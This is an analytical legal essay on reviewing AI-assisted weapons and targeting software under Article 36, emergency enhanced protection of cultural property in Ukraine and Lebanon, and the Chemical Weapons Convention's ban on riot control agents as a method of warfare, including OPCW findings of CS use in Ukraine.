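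Reviewers usually rely on technical descriptions, test results and medical studies. An AI system may pass its tests without anyone understanding why, because developers often cannot explain how a neural network, the kind of software behind most modern AI, reaches a particular answer. Even if a system has correctly told soldiers from civilians in every trial, the reviewer still doesn't know whether it responds to weapons and conduct or to some irrelevant feature of the test images. Buchan writes that such compliance "may be more luck than judgement".

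Training data cause a related problem. Developers may have had only limited, artificial or biased examples, and a system can behave unpredictably in surroundings those examples did not cover. Some systems also keep learning after deployment, so the system in the field gradually becomes different from the one the reviewers tested. An enemy can also interfere by hacking the software or changing how an object looks. Buchan gives the example of a school bus altered so that the system mistakes it for a military transport.

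Reviewers can respond by narrowing the permitted use, for example by restricting a system to defence or to stable and predictable surroundings, or by requiring direct human control throughout. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects its own targets. In tests it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer gives commanders a checklist so that they send it out only in the first set of conditions. Such restrictions protect only against weaknesses that the testers looked for.

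The company that built the system may hold most of the performance data. Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and proprietary claims can keep such data from government reviewers. A state can ask for more information when it buys a system. Under an Australian approach called "Lawful by Design", lawyers take part from the earliest stages of development, and Australian Defence Magazine reports that companies will have to show in their tenders how they have identified and reduced legal risks.

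### Lavender, Gospel and software that suggests targets

Much military AI only sorts information and makes suggestions, leaving the decisions to a person. Whether Article 36 covers such decision-support software depends on how broadly the term "means of warfare" applies. Three systems that Israel reportedly used in its war with Hamas after October 2023 make a good test. The facts below are from Buchan's summary of accounts by journalists and Human Rights Watch, so details may be incomplete or wrong.

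Lavender combines data from many sources to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as possible targets for bombing. Analysts check the suggestions, senior intelligence officers choose the targets, and other officers plan the attack. Gospel does the same for buildings and other structures. A third system, Where's Daddy?, tracks people the military has already marked until they reach their homes, where a strike is more likely to succeed than in a tunnel or bunker.

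Buchan concludes that all three are means of warfare. His test is whether a system collects and processes information that armed forces use in targeting. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not meet it.

Buchan's reading is the better one because the definition of a means of warfare depends on what the equipment adds to a force's capacity to attack. Software that finds targets adds to that capacity even if an officer makes the final decision on every strike. It would also be odd to review a bomb but not the software that proposed its target.

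Article 36 does not bind Israel, so none of this shows a breach, but it does suggest how much a state's choice of definition matters. American policy covers only weapons and weapon systems, so a tool like Lavender would need a review only if officials treated it as an integral part of a weapon. That is hard to argue when several people stand between the software and the strike. In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach*, Damian Copeland, who has conducted reviews for Australia for more than 15 years, proposes that states examine what an AI system does and whether international law regulates any of those functions, without having to classify the system first.

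Reviewers of Where's Daddy? would also have to look beyond the system's label. Attacking people at home endangers their families and neighbours, and the danger is harder to justify when the target is a junior fighter. Buchan argues that reviewers would have to warn commanders of this risk and require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each strike. They should also remind commanders to consider waiting until fewer people are present or using a smaller munition.

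### When the system changes after approval

Legal reviews suit equipment that stays the same for years, but AI developers frequently release new versions. Buchan and the Australian government disagree about what legal review these updates require.

Buchan argues that Article 36 requires another review only after a material change, and he rejects the idea that states must review AI systems continuously. The article's wording supports him, since the duty applies to "new" weapons. Other authorities use similar tests. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a handbook on cyber operations written by legal experts, distinguishes "significant changes" from "minor changes" that do not affect how a tool operates. US Army rules void the original legal opinion when soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects.

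Australia's 2024 guide extends the review of autonomous weapons to their whole life, including their time in service. Copeland describes three stages, in which lawyers tell the designers what the law requires, decide before use whether the weapon is lawful, and then monitor it while forces use it in conflict.

The two approaches would rarely give different results for a tank or a rifle, because an engineer can see what has changed. But nobody can tell whether a retrained AI model has changed materially without testing it, so even Buchan's rule requires testing each version, though not a new legal opinion each time.

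The approaches also differ when the software stays the same but the battlefield changes. At a symposium on the future of warfare in May 2025, lawyers and engineers discussed an enemy who lays tyres on his tanks so that an autonomous weapon no longer recognises them. Because nobody has modified the weapon, a material-change test may not require a new review. If the same trick made the weapon mistake farm vehicles for tanks, the original approval would rest on evidence that no longer held. Monitoring in service could catch this, which is a strong reason to prefer Australia's approach for AI, even though the text of Article 36 does not clearly require such monitoring. But monitoring would be expensive, and most states apparently haven't managed even a first review.

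### A language model bought in the middle of a war

Suppose a party to the Protocol has been fighting for eight months when it buys access to a commercial language model, an AI system that can write text and summarise documents. Its officers want the model to read intercepted messages and drone crews' reports and propose targets. The company updates the model every three weeks.

The model's civilian origin does not exempt it from review. Vestner and Borgesano write that software not made for military purposes should undergo review when a state acquires it for use in conflict. If the army wanted the model only to schedule truck repairs, Article 36 would probably not apply. But the model will inform the choice of targets, so it is a means of warfare under Buchan's test, and the army must review it before using it.

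No treaty specifically bans such a model, so the reviewers apply the general rules, above all distinction and precautions in attack. They need to know how often the model mistakes a civilian for a fighter in the languages and dialects used in this war. They can't learn this from the company's published test scores, but the army could collect messages from 1,000 people it already knows to be civilians and count how many the model marks as fighters. If it marks 10, the reviewers might approve the model on condition that an analyst reads the original messages behind every suggestion and that nobody uses it for a dialect outside the test.

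Three weeks later the company replaces the model. The new model has the same purpose and screen layout, but on the same test it marks 40 civilians as fighters, four times as many as the old one did. Any sensible reading of "material change" covers that increase. But the army would notice it only by repeating the test, because the new model's summaries may well be more fluent and convincing.

A full review after every update is unrealistic. If each one took two months, the company would have replaced the model two or three times before the reviewers finished. The army could instead insist on a fixed version until the reviewers have cleared its successor. It could also approve the model on condition that the test is repeated after each update, with a full review whenever the results get worse or officers want to use the model for something else. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, both US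 Army lawyers, suggest a similar division in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, with headquarters reviewing the basic system and lawyers in the theatre of war reviewing modifications.

With a fixed version, the army would have to wait for improvements that might reduce errors or stop the enemy from deceiving the model. Whether the army can keep a fixed version also depends on the contract. Goussac and Liivoja point out that armies acquire some AI more like a service than like goods, and a customer that uses a company's model over a network may have no old version to keep unless it negotiated for one.

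### Reviews under time pressure

Article 36 contains no exception for urgency or military necessity. A state at war must still decide whether a weapon is lawful before using it. But the article prescribes no procedure or minimum length for the review, so a state may carry it out quickly if it does so properly.

Some governments have provided for reviews when time is short. When an American unit urgently needed an answer about a weapon the army had already reviewed, Parks gave a verbal opinion and followed it with a written one within a day or two. In Belgium, legal advisers may assess a weapon themselves if the commission cannot meet in time, for instance when troops abroad need to use another country's ammunition. Germany reviews cyber tools alongside the planning of the operation in which it will use them. The US Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019) expressly requires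 review even for purchases under a "rapid fielding initiative".

Under a separate Pentagon policy, senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense reports that the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of this review "in cases of urgent military need". A government can waive a rule it made for itself, but Article 36 gives the Protocol's parties no power to waive the reviews it requires.

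Ukraine offers the largest recent test, since both it and Russia are parties to the Protocol. Ukrainian soldiers have put old Soviet hand grenades into plastic anglers' bait containers, set them to explode on impact and dropped them from commercial drones. Alcala finds up to three matters for review: the armed drone, the altered grenade and the practice of dropping the grenade from the drone. He also cites a report that units shared such modifications in chat groups and used them in the field "with little oversight". Ukraine has since published a voluntary report on its compliance with humanitarian law, and the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s New Voluntary Report on the Implementation of IHL* notes that it covers the review of new weapons. This shows official attention to the duty, but not how often lawyers reviewed modified drones before soldiers used them.

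Alcala would let legal advisers in the field decide whether a modification is serious enough for a national review. An artillery shell with slightly more range could go straight into use, but one altered to scatter smaller bombs would need a national review first. Michael Meier goes further in the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025), published after the Pentagon ordered faster purchases of small drones. He wants lawyers close to the front to conduct the reviews themselves, with help from the specialists who do them now. McKee and Colclough also want unit lawyers to make the first assessment, because an army may have to update its targeting software within hours when the enemy finds a new way to deceive it.

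These proposals would help with grenades and drones, whose effects a soldier can observe on a firing range, but they are harder to defend for AI. The quick American opinions concerned weapons the army had already reviewed, and Belgium's example is ammunition already in service with another state. An unfamiliar AI model has no such record, and Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers would have the technical knowledge to judge one in the field. A brigade's lawyer could apply the law to a new version within hours only if specialists had built the tests beforehand.

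## Cultural property: emergency listing for stricter protection

Under the treaties on cultural property, a committee of twelve states can place a particular museum or monument under stricter protection after fighting has started, whereas Article 36 leaves each state to judge its own weapons. This makes the cultural property treaties the closest precedent for a treaty that would list particular AI facilities or functions for protection in war.

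The *Hague Convention for the Protection of Cultural Property* (1954) covers works of art, manuscripts, archaeological objects, books and archives, along with the museums, libraries and refuges that hold them and "centers containing monuments". It had 136 parties in December 2025, according to Armenia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). A Second Protocol of 1999 added a stricter level of protection, and only parties to the Convention can join it. Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office published the text as *Second Protocol to the Hague Convention of 1954* (2017), a few months before Britain joined.

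### General and special protection

General protection applies automatically to all property "of great importance to the cultural heritage of every people". A belligerent may not attack such property or use it in a way likely to expose it to damage. Both duties have an exception for imperative military necessity, so a commander can plead necessity for shelling a monastery or for putting his own guns in one. Fobbe (2025) points out in *How to protect outstanding cultural heritage from the ravages of war* that the duty to prevent theft and looting has no such exception. He also thinks that general protection covers too much property to be of practical help. Many countries have tens of thousands of registered sites, and no army can guard them all.

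The 1954 Convention created special protection for a small number of refuges and monuments. To qualify, a site had to be an "adequate distance" from large industrial centres and important military objectives, which ruled out much of the cultural property in cities. The Soviet Union did not apply for it, because its historic centres were also centres of political and industrial power. The Convention's parties discussed the meaning of "adequate distance" in 1962 without reaching a conclusion, according to *How the Guidelines for the Implementation of the 1999 Second Protocol* (2022). States have registered only eighteen sites, nine of them Mexican sites added in 2015.

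Any party to the Convention could also hold up a registration by objecting. When war reached the Cambodian province of Siem Reap in 1972, the government asked for special protection for the temples of Angkor. Cuba, Egypt, Romania and Yugoslavia objected that the government was not legitimate. Arbitration was possible but would have been slow and expensive. The head of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, could not register the temples provisionally either, because the rules allowed this only for requests made in peacetime.

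The Protocol's drafters dropped the distance requirement, ended the power of a single state to block a listing, and allowed requests in wartime. They called the new level enhanced protection.

### When a commander may attack

The Protocol also tightened general protection between its own parties, so there are four sets of conditions to compare.

| Protection | When an attack is allowed | Who must decide | Warning |
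|---|---|---|---|
| General, 1954 Convention (Article 4) | When military necessity imperatively requires it | No rank given | None required |
| General, between parties to the Protocol (Article 6) | While the property's function makes it a military objective and no feasible alternative offers a similar advantage | Commander of a battalion or larger force, or of a smaller one if circumstances leave no choice | Effective advance warning whenever circumstances permit |
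| Special, 1954 Convention (Article 11) | While the enemy violates the site's immunity, or in exceptional cases of unavoidable military necessity | For the necessity exception, commander of a division or larger force | If the enemy is in violation, a request to stop, where possible; otherwise, reasonable notice whenever circumstances permit |
| Enhanced, Protocol (Article 13) | While the site's use makes it a military objective and an attack is the only feasible way to end that use | Highest operational level of command, unless immediate self-defence does not permit | Effective warning and reasonable time to stop the use, with the same exception |

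Suppose enemy soldiers are guiding drones from the roof of a national library, and a battalion commander wants to shell it. Under the 1954 rules on general protection, he may do so without asking a superior or warning anyone if he judges it imperatively necessary. If both states are parties to the Protocol, he must first consider whether an alternative, such as jamming the drones, would give a similar advantage, and he must warn the enemy if he can.

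If the library has enhanced protection, the commander may shell it only if that is the only feasible way to end the use of the roof, and he must choose weapons and methods that limit the damage. The order must also come from the highest operational level of command, and the soldiers there must have a warning and time to leave. If the drones are already attacking his men, he may be able to act without the order, the warning or the delay, but the other two requirements still apply.

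Enhanced protection also narrows the grounds for treating a site as a target. Fobbe notes that only a site's use can make it a military objective, so an old fortress does not become one simply because it stands on a strategic hill. When Canada joined, it declared that under general protection a site's location, nature or purpose can be enough.

Canada and France also declared that any cultural property that becomes a military objective may be attacked under the Convention's exception for imperative military necessity. Neither declaration excludes property under enhanced protection. The two states may have had only general protection in mind, but a commander who read the declarations literally could avoid the stricter conditions of Article 13.

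A state that asks for a listing restricts its own forces even more tightly than the enemy's. Under general protection, an army may put troops in a museum if it has no other feasible way to gain a similar advantage. Article 12 of the Protocol bans any use of a site under enhanced protection, or of its immediate surroundings, in support of military action, with no exception for military necessity.

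### Getting on the list, and losing protection

Article 10 of the Protocol sets three conditions for enhanced protection:

- the property is cultural heritage "of the greatest importance for humanity";
- domestic law recognises its exceptional value and gives it the highest level of protection;
- nobody uses it for military purposes or to shield military sites, and the state that controls it has declared that it will not be used in this way.

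UNESCO's guidelines allow heritage of national or regional value to qualify if it is unique or its loss would be irretrievable. Single objects can qualify too, and Fobbe gives the *Mona Lisa* as an example.

The state with jurisdiction or control over a site applies to the Committee for the Protection of Cultural Property in the Event of Armed Conflict. The Protocol's parties elect the Committee's twelve members. Other parties then have sixty days to comment on the application. Their comments must be factual and address only the three conditions, so a repeat of the Angkor objection would not be allowed. The Committee normally decides by a two-thirds majority, but needs four-fifths if another party has commented. Members may not vote on property affected by a conflict in which they are fighting.

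In exceptional cases, the Committee can list a site whose state does not yet have the necessary laws, as long as the state asks for international help. In December 2016 it listed the Tomb of Askia in Mali on this basis and gave the government eighteen months to pass the laws, along with a grant to help. In 2018 it allowed two more years because of the security situation.

The Committee may suspend or cancel a site's enhanced protection if the site no longer meets the conditions or if someone has seriously violated the ban on military use. A site also loses enhanced protection, without a Committee decision, for as long as its use makes it a military objective. In practice the opposing commander judges this first. The Committee decides which sites go on the list, but it cannot rule during a battle on whether a particular site is still immune. A site that loses enhanced protection keeps general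 protection.

Article 15 makes it a crime to intentionally attack a site under enhanced protection in violation of these rules, even if the attack causes no damage. Using the site or its immediate surroundings to support military action is also a crime, so defenders can be guilty as well as attackers. Any party to the Protocol with a suspect in its territory must extradite him or send the case to its prosecutors, wherever the crime took place. The same duty applies to extensive destruction of cultural property under general protection.

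### Listing after a war has begun

Under Article 11(9), a party to the conflict may make an emergency request, "upon the outbreak of hostilities", for enhanced protection of property under its jurisdiction or control. The stricter duties begin only when the Committee puts the site on the list, whereas under the Geneva Conventions the fighting itself triggers the duties.

The Committee must immediately pass the request to the parties to the conflict and consider their comments quickly, without the usual sixty-day period. It must decide as soon as possible, and approval needs four-fifths of the members present and voting, even if the request is uncontested. If all twelve members vote, that is ten votes, compared with eight for an uncontested request in peacetime.

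Emergency listing relaxes only the condition on domestic law. It makes sense to postpone that requirement, because a parliament under bombardment may be unable to pass a heritage law. The site must still be of the greatest importance for humanity, and the state must still promise not to use it for military purposes. Without that promise, a government could request immunity for a building where it keeps its own troops.

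Emergency protection is provisional, "pending the outcome of the regular procedure". The Protocol sets no fixed term or deadline, and the listing does not lapse when the fighting ends, so it could outlast the war. The Committee could also replace it with an ordinary listing while the war continues.

Article 44 also lets a state join the Protocol faster during an armed conflict. The Protocol normally binds a new party after three months, but it binds a state already in a conflict immediately. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Second Protocol to the Hague Convention of 1954*, records that Ukraine's accession took effect on 30 June 2020, the day it was deposited. Mali asked for immediate effect in November 2012.

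The better-known World Heritage status takes much longer to obtain. Before the 2003 war, Iraq tried to have hundreds of sites added quickly to the World Heritage List, but UNESCO said this would take at least eighteen months. World Heritage listing would not have given the sites any legal protection in war beyond that of the 1954 Convention.

### Ukraine and Lebanon

On 7 September 2023, the Committee granted provisional enhanced protection to 20 Ukrainian sites. They include the Kyiv Pechersk Lavra monastery, the historic centre of Lviv and the Derzhprom building in Kharkiv, according to the Kyiv Independent's *UNESCO adds 20 Ukrainian cultural heritage sites to enhanced protection list*. Ukraine's Ministry of Culture and Information Policy reports in *UNESCO has inscribed 20 cultural heritage sites of Ukraine on the list* that the defence ministry helped prepare the request. That was sensible,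 since the army would have to keep the promise not to use the sites. Ukraine was a member of the Committee, but the Protocol barred it from voting on its own request.

The decision came eighteen months after Russia's full-scale invasion. The Committee could have met sooner, since emergency money for Ukraine was on its agenda in March 2022. The phrase "upon the outbreak of hostilities" has evidently not required a state to apply in the first days of a war.

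The 2023 request left out sites in occupied territory, as well as Chernihiv and the historic centre of Odesa (RISU's *UNESCO adds 20 cultural heritage sites in Ukraine to the list*). It may have left out the occupied sites because, under the Protocol, the state that controls a site must promise not to use it militarily. By December 2024 Ukraine had 27 sites on the list, the latest two being the Odesa Literary Museum and Babyn Yar, where the Nazis murdered 33,771 Jews in 1941 (The Art Newspaper's *Unesco beefs up protection for cultural heritage in Ukraine* (2024)). On 4 December 2025 the Committee added another 19, for a total of 46 (Interfax-Ukraine's *19 Ukrainian sites added to UNESCO's Intl List of Cultural Property* (2025)).

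Lebanon's first request moved much faster. UNESCO called a special session on 30 October 2024 (UNESCO, *Lebanon*, 2024), and on 18 November the Committee listed 34 sites, including Baalbek, Tyre and the National Museum of Beirut. After a new war began in the Middle East on 28 February 2026, Lebanon applied again. Two-thirds of the Committee's members supported its request for a meeting (UNESCO, 2026), and on 1 April the Committee listed 39 more sites.

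The newer sites include ten in Tripoli and a large group of historic buildings in Saida. Another is Beit Beirut, now a museum, in a mansion that snipers occupied during the Lebanese civil war (Mullally, *Unesco grants enhanced protection to 39 cultural sites in Lebanon*). The Committee also approved more than $100,000 for emergency work, a large sum for a system whose entire fund held just under $500,000 in March 2022.

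Lebanon may struggle to keep its promise not to use the sites militarily. The government made the promise while Hezbollah, an armed group outside its command, was fighting Israel on Lebanese soil. If Hezbollah put a rocket launcher in the courtyard of a listed mosque, the mosque could lose its enhanced protection for as long as the launcher stayed, even if the government had tried to keep the launcher out.

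Fobbe's figure of 17 listed sites dates from 2019. Adding 46 Ukrainian and 73 Lebanese sites gives at least 136, assuming that the Committee has removed none, and other countries may have added more. Most of the listed sites are therefore in two countries that applied during a war. At the pace Fobbe found before 2019, about two sites a year, adding those 119 sites would have taken about sixty years.

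### Damage before and after listing

Some sites were damaged before the Committee listed them. In July 2023 Russian forces bombed a historic building in the zone around Lviv's World Heritage site, two months before the Committee listed the city centre (Tsimitakis, 2023, in *Protecting Ukraine's Heritage*). By November 2024 Israeli bombardment had already badly damaged historic places in Lebanon, above all in Tyre, according to L'Orient Today's *UNESCO places 34 Lebanese heritage sites under reinforced protection*.

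The damage continued after the sites were listed. A Russian attack damaged the Derzhprom building, and the Committee approved a mission to inspect it once conditions were safe enough. According to the Babyn Yar National Historical Memorial Reserve, the Committee also commissioned a $50,000 study of the legal consequences of violating a listed site's immunity. In April 2026, Krista Pikkat of UNESCO said the agency had verified new damage at Tyre (UN Geneva's *World Heritage protection during the war in the Middle East*).

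Five castles in southern Lebanon, under enhanced protection since November 2024, have suffered extensive damage (allAfrica, 2026), though some of it may predate the listing. In July 2026 Israeli forces were occupying three of them, including Beaufort, and the Lebanese authorities could not reach them (Geranpayeh, 2026, in *Sites in Iran, Lebanon and Palestine among 25 new additions*).

These cases show that listing does not guarantee a site's safety, but they don't show whether it reduces damage. Governments ask for protection where they expect attacks, so listed sites would probably suffer more damage than others even if listing helped. A fair test would compare listed sites with similar unlisted sites equally close to the fighting, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The record of damage is also incomplete. By mid-April 2026, UNESCO had received reports of damage to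 more than 20 sites in the Middle East war and had confirmed damage at five.

Damage to a listed site does not prove a violation. The Protocol forbids making the site the object of attack, but a bomb aimed at a lawful target nearby may also damage it. Whether that is unlawful depends on the precautions the attacker took and on whether the expected harm was excessive, neither of which can be determined from satellite pictures.

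Some states have worried that a public list could give an enemy a list of targets. Fobbe finds this unconvincing because the Islamic State destroyed much of Iraq's heritage without needing a list, and many armies keep no-strike lists to which they could add the listed sites. These points answer the objection for famous monuments, but they are weaker for a little-known archive that an enemy might not otherwise have noticed.

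### Belligerents outside the Protocol

The system's main weakness is that the Protocol does not bind a belligerent that has not joined it. The Dutch database listed 93 parties in August 2026, including Ukraine, Lebanon and Iran. Russia, Israel and the United States have neither signed nor joined it.

Under Article 3(2), the Protocol's parties owe its duties to one another. They owe them to an enemy outside the Protocol only if that enemy accepts the rules, and only for as long as it applies them. Russia and Israel are outside the Protocol, and nothing suggests that either has accepted its rules. So in the wars where the emergency procedure has been used most, the Protocol did not require the attacker to obtain an order from its highest command or give the defenders time to leave.

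The same gap affects criminal liability. Article 16 excludes soldiers and other nationals of states outside the Protocol from liability under it, unless they serve in a party's armed forces. Belgium has declared that it will prosecute offences under the Protocol regardless of this exclusion, but most parties have not.

Official statements often leave this out. In *5th extraordinary meeting of the Committee*, Hind Ghrayeb, Lebanon's delegate to UNESCO, writes that enhanced protection "ensures that protected sites cannot be targeted by military attack". ICOMOS Lebanon, the national branch of an international body of heritage experts, is more careful, noting that Israel has not joined the Protocol but that the 1954 Convention still binds it fully.

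That is the main reply to the objection, and it applies to Russia and the United States too, since both are parties to the 1954 Convention. Customary law also forbids attacks on cultural property that is not a military objective, so an unprovoked strike on a listed cathedral is illegal even if the attacker never signed the Protocol.

The reply is weaker once soldiers are in the cathedral, because the attacker can then invoke the 1954 exception for imperative military necessity, which requires neither a senior officer's approval nor a warning. The requirements for approval and warning are much of what a government gains from an emergency listing, but they do not bind an enemy outside the Protocol.

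A listing may still help convict someone later. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2005 that World Heritage status protected all the property in the Old Town of Dubrovnik under international criminal law. Fobbe argues that enhanced protection would be similarly clear evidence in a trial under customary law or the statute of the International Criminal Court. An officer who shelled a site on a published list would at least find it hard to claim he had not known what it was.

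## Riot control agents: allowed to police, banned in warfare

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows police to fire tear gas at rioters but bans soldiers from dropping it into an enemy trench. Whether each use is lawful depends on its purpose. The convention has no list for tear gas like the committee's list that the Second Protocol on cultural property uses to mark what is protected.

The Convention has 193 parties, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitors compliance.

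Riot control agents are chemicals that quickly irritate the eyes and airways or disable people, with effects that pass soon after exposure ends. The most relevant here is CS, a common tear gas. Article II(9)(d) of the Convention includes "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes" among the purposes for which parties may use toxic chemicals, so a government may make, buy and store tear gas. It must tell the OPCW which agents it holds for riot control, but not how much of each. Under Article I(5), each party undertakes "not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare".

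During a war, the police may still use tear gas against looters, even in a city near the front, because the ban covers only the use of riot control agents as part of the fighting. The ban applies in civil wars as well as wars between states.

The Convention defines neither "law enforcement" nor "method of warfare", and governments have stretched the first term. In October 2002, Russian security forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages, more than 120 of whom died. Russia treated the use of the gas as law enforcement. The Convention's parties decided only in December 2021, by a vote, that spraying such drugs as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement purposes.

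### Why armies may not use what police may

A soldier who sees gas coming cannot tell what it is. After a grenade fell into a Ukrainian trench in September 2024, the man who went to look noticed a pungent smell, his eyes watered and he salivated heavily. Nerve agents, which can kill within minutes, also cause tears and salivation. Two laboratories later identified the substance as CS, but the OPCW did not publish their results until two months after the attack, and a commander under attack has to decide at once whether to retaliate with gas.

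Armies have moved from tear gas to lethal gas before. French troops used tear gas in 1914, and German forces released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915. In its war with Iran, Iraq reportedly used tear gas in 1982 and mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs, in 1983. These sequences don't prove that the first gas led to the second, but they show that an army can get used to gas by starting with the mildest kind.

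Tear gas can also make other weapons deadlier, because it forces soldiers out of trenches that protect them from bullets and shell fragments. American forces used thousands of tonnes of CS tear gas in Vietnam, often to drive fighters out of tunnels and bunkers. The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* cites Western intelligence findings that Russian troops have used gas to drive Ukrainians into the open and then fired on them. The usual argument that tear gas is less lethal makes sense for police who want a crowd to go home, but not for an army that shoots the people it drives out.

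Opponents of the ban argue that it can leave soldiers with only lethal weapons. Shortly before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, complained to Congress that American troops were often allowed to kill someone but not to use a riot control agent on him. If gunmen are hiding in a cave with their families, tear gas might bring everyone out alive, whereas a grenade would kill them all. The objection is serious in individual cases, but enemy soldiers cannot know that the gas is meant to save lives, and the ban exists largely because of how they might respond.

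### The American exceptions

The United States had its own policy on tear gas before the Convention existed. President Ford (1975), in *Executive Order 11850*, promised that American forces would not be the first to use such agents in a war, but made an exception for "defensive military modes to save lives". The order requires the president's approval in advance. The text released by the White House (1975) gives four examples:

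- controlling riots in areas under direct American military control, including riots by prisoners of war;
- situations in which an enemy uses civilians to mask or screen an attack, and gas could reduce or avoid civilian casualties;
- rescuing downed aircrews, passengers and escaping prisoners in remote areas;
- protecting convoys behind the combat zone from civil disturbances, terrorists and paramilitary organisations.

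When the US Senate approved the Convention in 1997, it forbade the president to alter or cancel the order. Successive American governments have treated the examples as compatible with Article I(5), but many other parties read the ban more strictly.

The first example fits the Convention easily, but the third does not. Gas used to keep enemy infantry away from a pilot who has parachuted into a forest is a weapon in a fight between two armies, however good the reason for using it. The convoy example depends on who the attackers are, because a hungry crowd is a policing problem, while an organised armed group may be a belligerent. For human shields, much depends on what the troops do after the gas has spread. They can plausibly call it law enforcement if they pull the civilians out and arrest the gunmen, but if they shoot the gunmen while they are blinded, they have used gas as a method of warfare.

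### A prison camp, an occupied town and a trench

Suppose 400 prisoners of war tear down an inner fence and start beating a guard. The camp's commander may use tear gas to stop them. The prisoners are enemy soldiers, but they are in his custody and no longer in combat, so restoring order among them is closer to policing than to battle. He must still follow the Third Geneva Convention, which treats the use of weapons against prisoners as an extreme measure and requires a warning first. He may not use the gas on an enemy unit that attacks the camp to free the prisoners.

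The distinction is harder to apply during an occupation, because an occupying army has a duty to maintain public order and often does so with the same soldiers who fought their way in. They may use tear gas on residents who throw stones at a town hall, but not to flush resistance fighters out of a cellar before an assault. When a few fighters shoot from among the stone-throwers, both rules seem to apply to the same crowd, and the officer has to judge whether the gas is for riot control or combat. The officer could get this wrong in good faith, or could easily pass off combat use as riot control.

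Soldiers who use gas to drive defenders out of a trench are clearly using it as a method of warfare, even if they hope to take everyone alive. The American order would not permit this either, since storming a trench is not a defensive use.

### What laboratories found in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have accused each other of using banned chemicals since 2022. The Kyiv Independent reported that in May 2024 the OPCW considered both sides' claims insufficiently substantiated. Ukraine then asked for help under Article VIII of the Convention, and the OPCW has since published three reports on samples from the Dnipropetrovsk region.

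The first, by the OPCW (2024), concerned the trench near the village of Illinka. On 20 September 2024 five border guards heard a drone and then something hitting the ground. Two days later, Ukrainian investigators collected two soil samples and a spent grenade marked "RG-Vo" in Cyrillic letters. Two laboratories independently found CS in the grenade and in the soil beside it.

The second report covered three incidents in October 2024. According to the OPCW (2025), all the grenades collected from dugouts at an observation post and a resting position contained CS or related compounds.

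The third, the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), has the most detailed account of how the gas might have arrived. On 28 February 2025, a guard near the village of Mariivka intercepted a drone's video signal and saw that the drone was heading for his dugout. His commander shot at it from about 30 metres, and it crashed and burned. The laboratories found CS in the two grenades lying with the wreck and very low levels of it on the drone's frame. Those traces are consistent with the drone having carried the grenades, although smoke from the fire could also have left them.

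OPCW staff received all of these samples from Ukraine and collected none themselves. They interviewed witnesses and checked the seals, the paperwork, and the dates and locations stored in the photos and videos. They concluded that the chain of custody, the record of who had held each sample, was intact, which makes it hard to argue that somebody tampered with the samples on the way to the laboratory. It doesn't establish who dropped the grenades. According to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, the OPCW's secretariat says that its mandate never included finding out where the grenades came from.

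### Who used it, and how often

On 17 November 2026, Ukraine sent the Convention's parties the results of its own criminal investigation, which blames Russian forces for the Illinka attack. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) describes the investigation as the first to connect the gas to the Russian military. The investigators relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel, which they say shows the grenade falling from a drone. They also traced this type of grenade from a Russian state factory to a military arsenal and on to units at the front, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*.

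Two days later, Ukrainian prosecutors named a suspect, Colonel Petro Popov, who commands Russia's 345th Air Assault Regiment. They allege that his troops dropped at least seven CS grenades on border guards between September 2024 and January 2025. No court has tested the allegation. UNN's *A Russian colonel was notified of suspicion* reports that the OPCW secretariat confirmed that Ukraine had collected, documented and preserved the evidence to the organisation's standards. The secretariat did not itself find that Russia was responsible, although the article's summary says the OPCW "confirmed the attribution of the evidence".

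Ukraine recorded more than 6,900 incidents between February 2023 and February 2025, with over 2,100 soldiers seeking treatment and three deaths (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine provides The Hague with proof of Russian chemical weapons violations*, 2025). By 30 November 2026 the total had roughly doubled to 14,189, and 3,664 soldiers had sought medical help (UA.News, *Rosja użyła broni chemicznej na froncie ponad 14 tysięcy razy*, 2026). These figures come from one side in the war. The three OPCW reports cover five incidents between them, and Ukraine could not specify the munition in most of the cases it had recorded by July 2025 (Ukraine, 2025). The laboratory results therefore cannot confirm the total, or that every incident involved tear gas.

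The University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents* reports that the United States has separately accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and imposed sanctions. It also mentions a Russian battalion commander who claimed in May 2023 to have dropped chemical grenades on Ukrainian soldiers.

Russia's envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, called the accusations against Russia "absolutely groundless" on 24 November 2026 and said that Ukraine itself uses chloropicrin and riot control agents (quoted in TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*). Ukraine says it does not use riot control agents in the war. Tarabrin also claimed that Ukraine's 79-page report rests on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). Russian diplomats had earlier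 argued that a request for technical assistance does not entitle the OPCW to interview witnesses, according to TASS.

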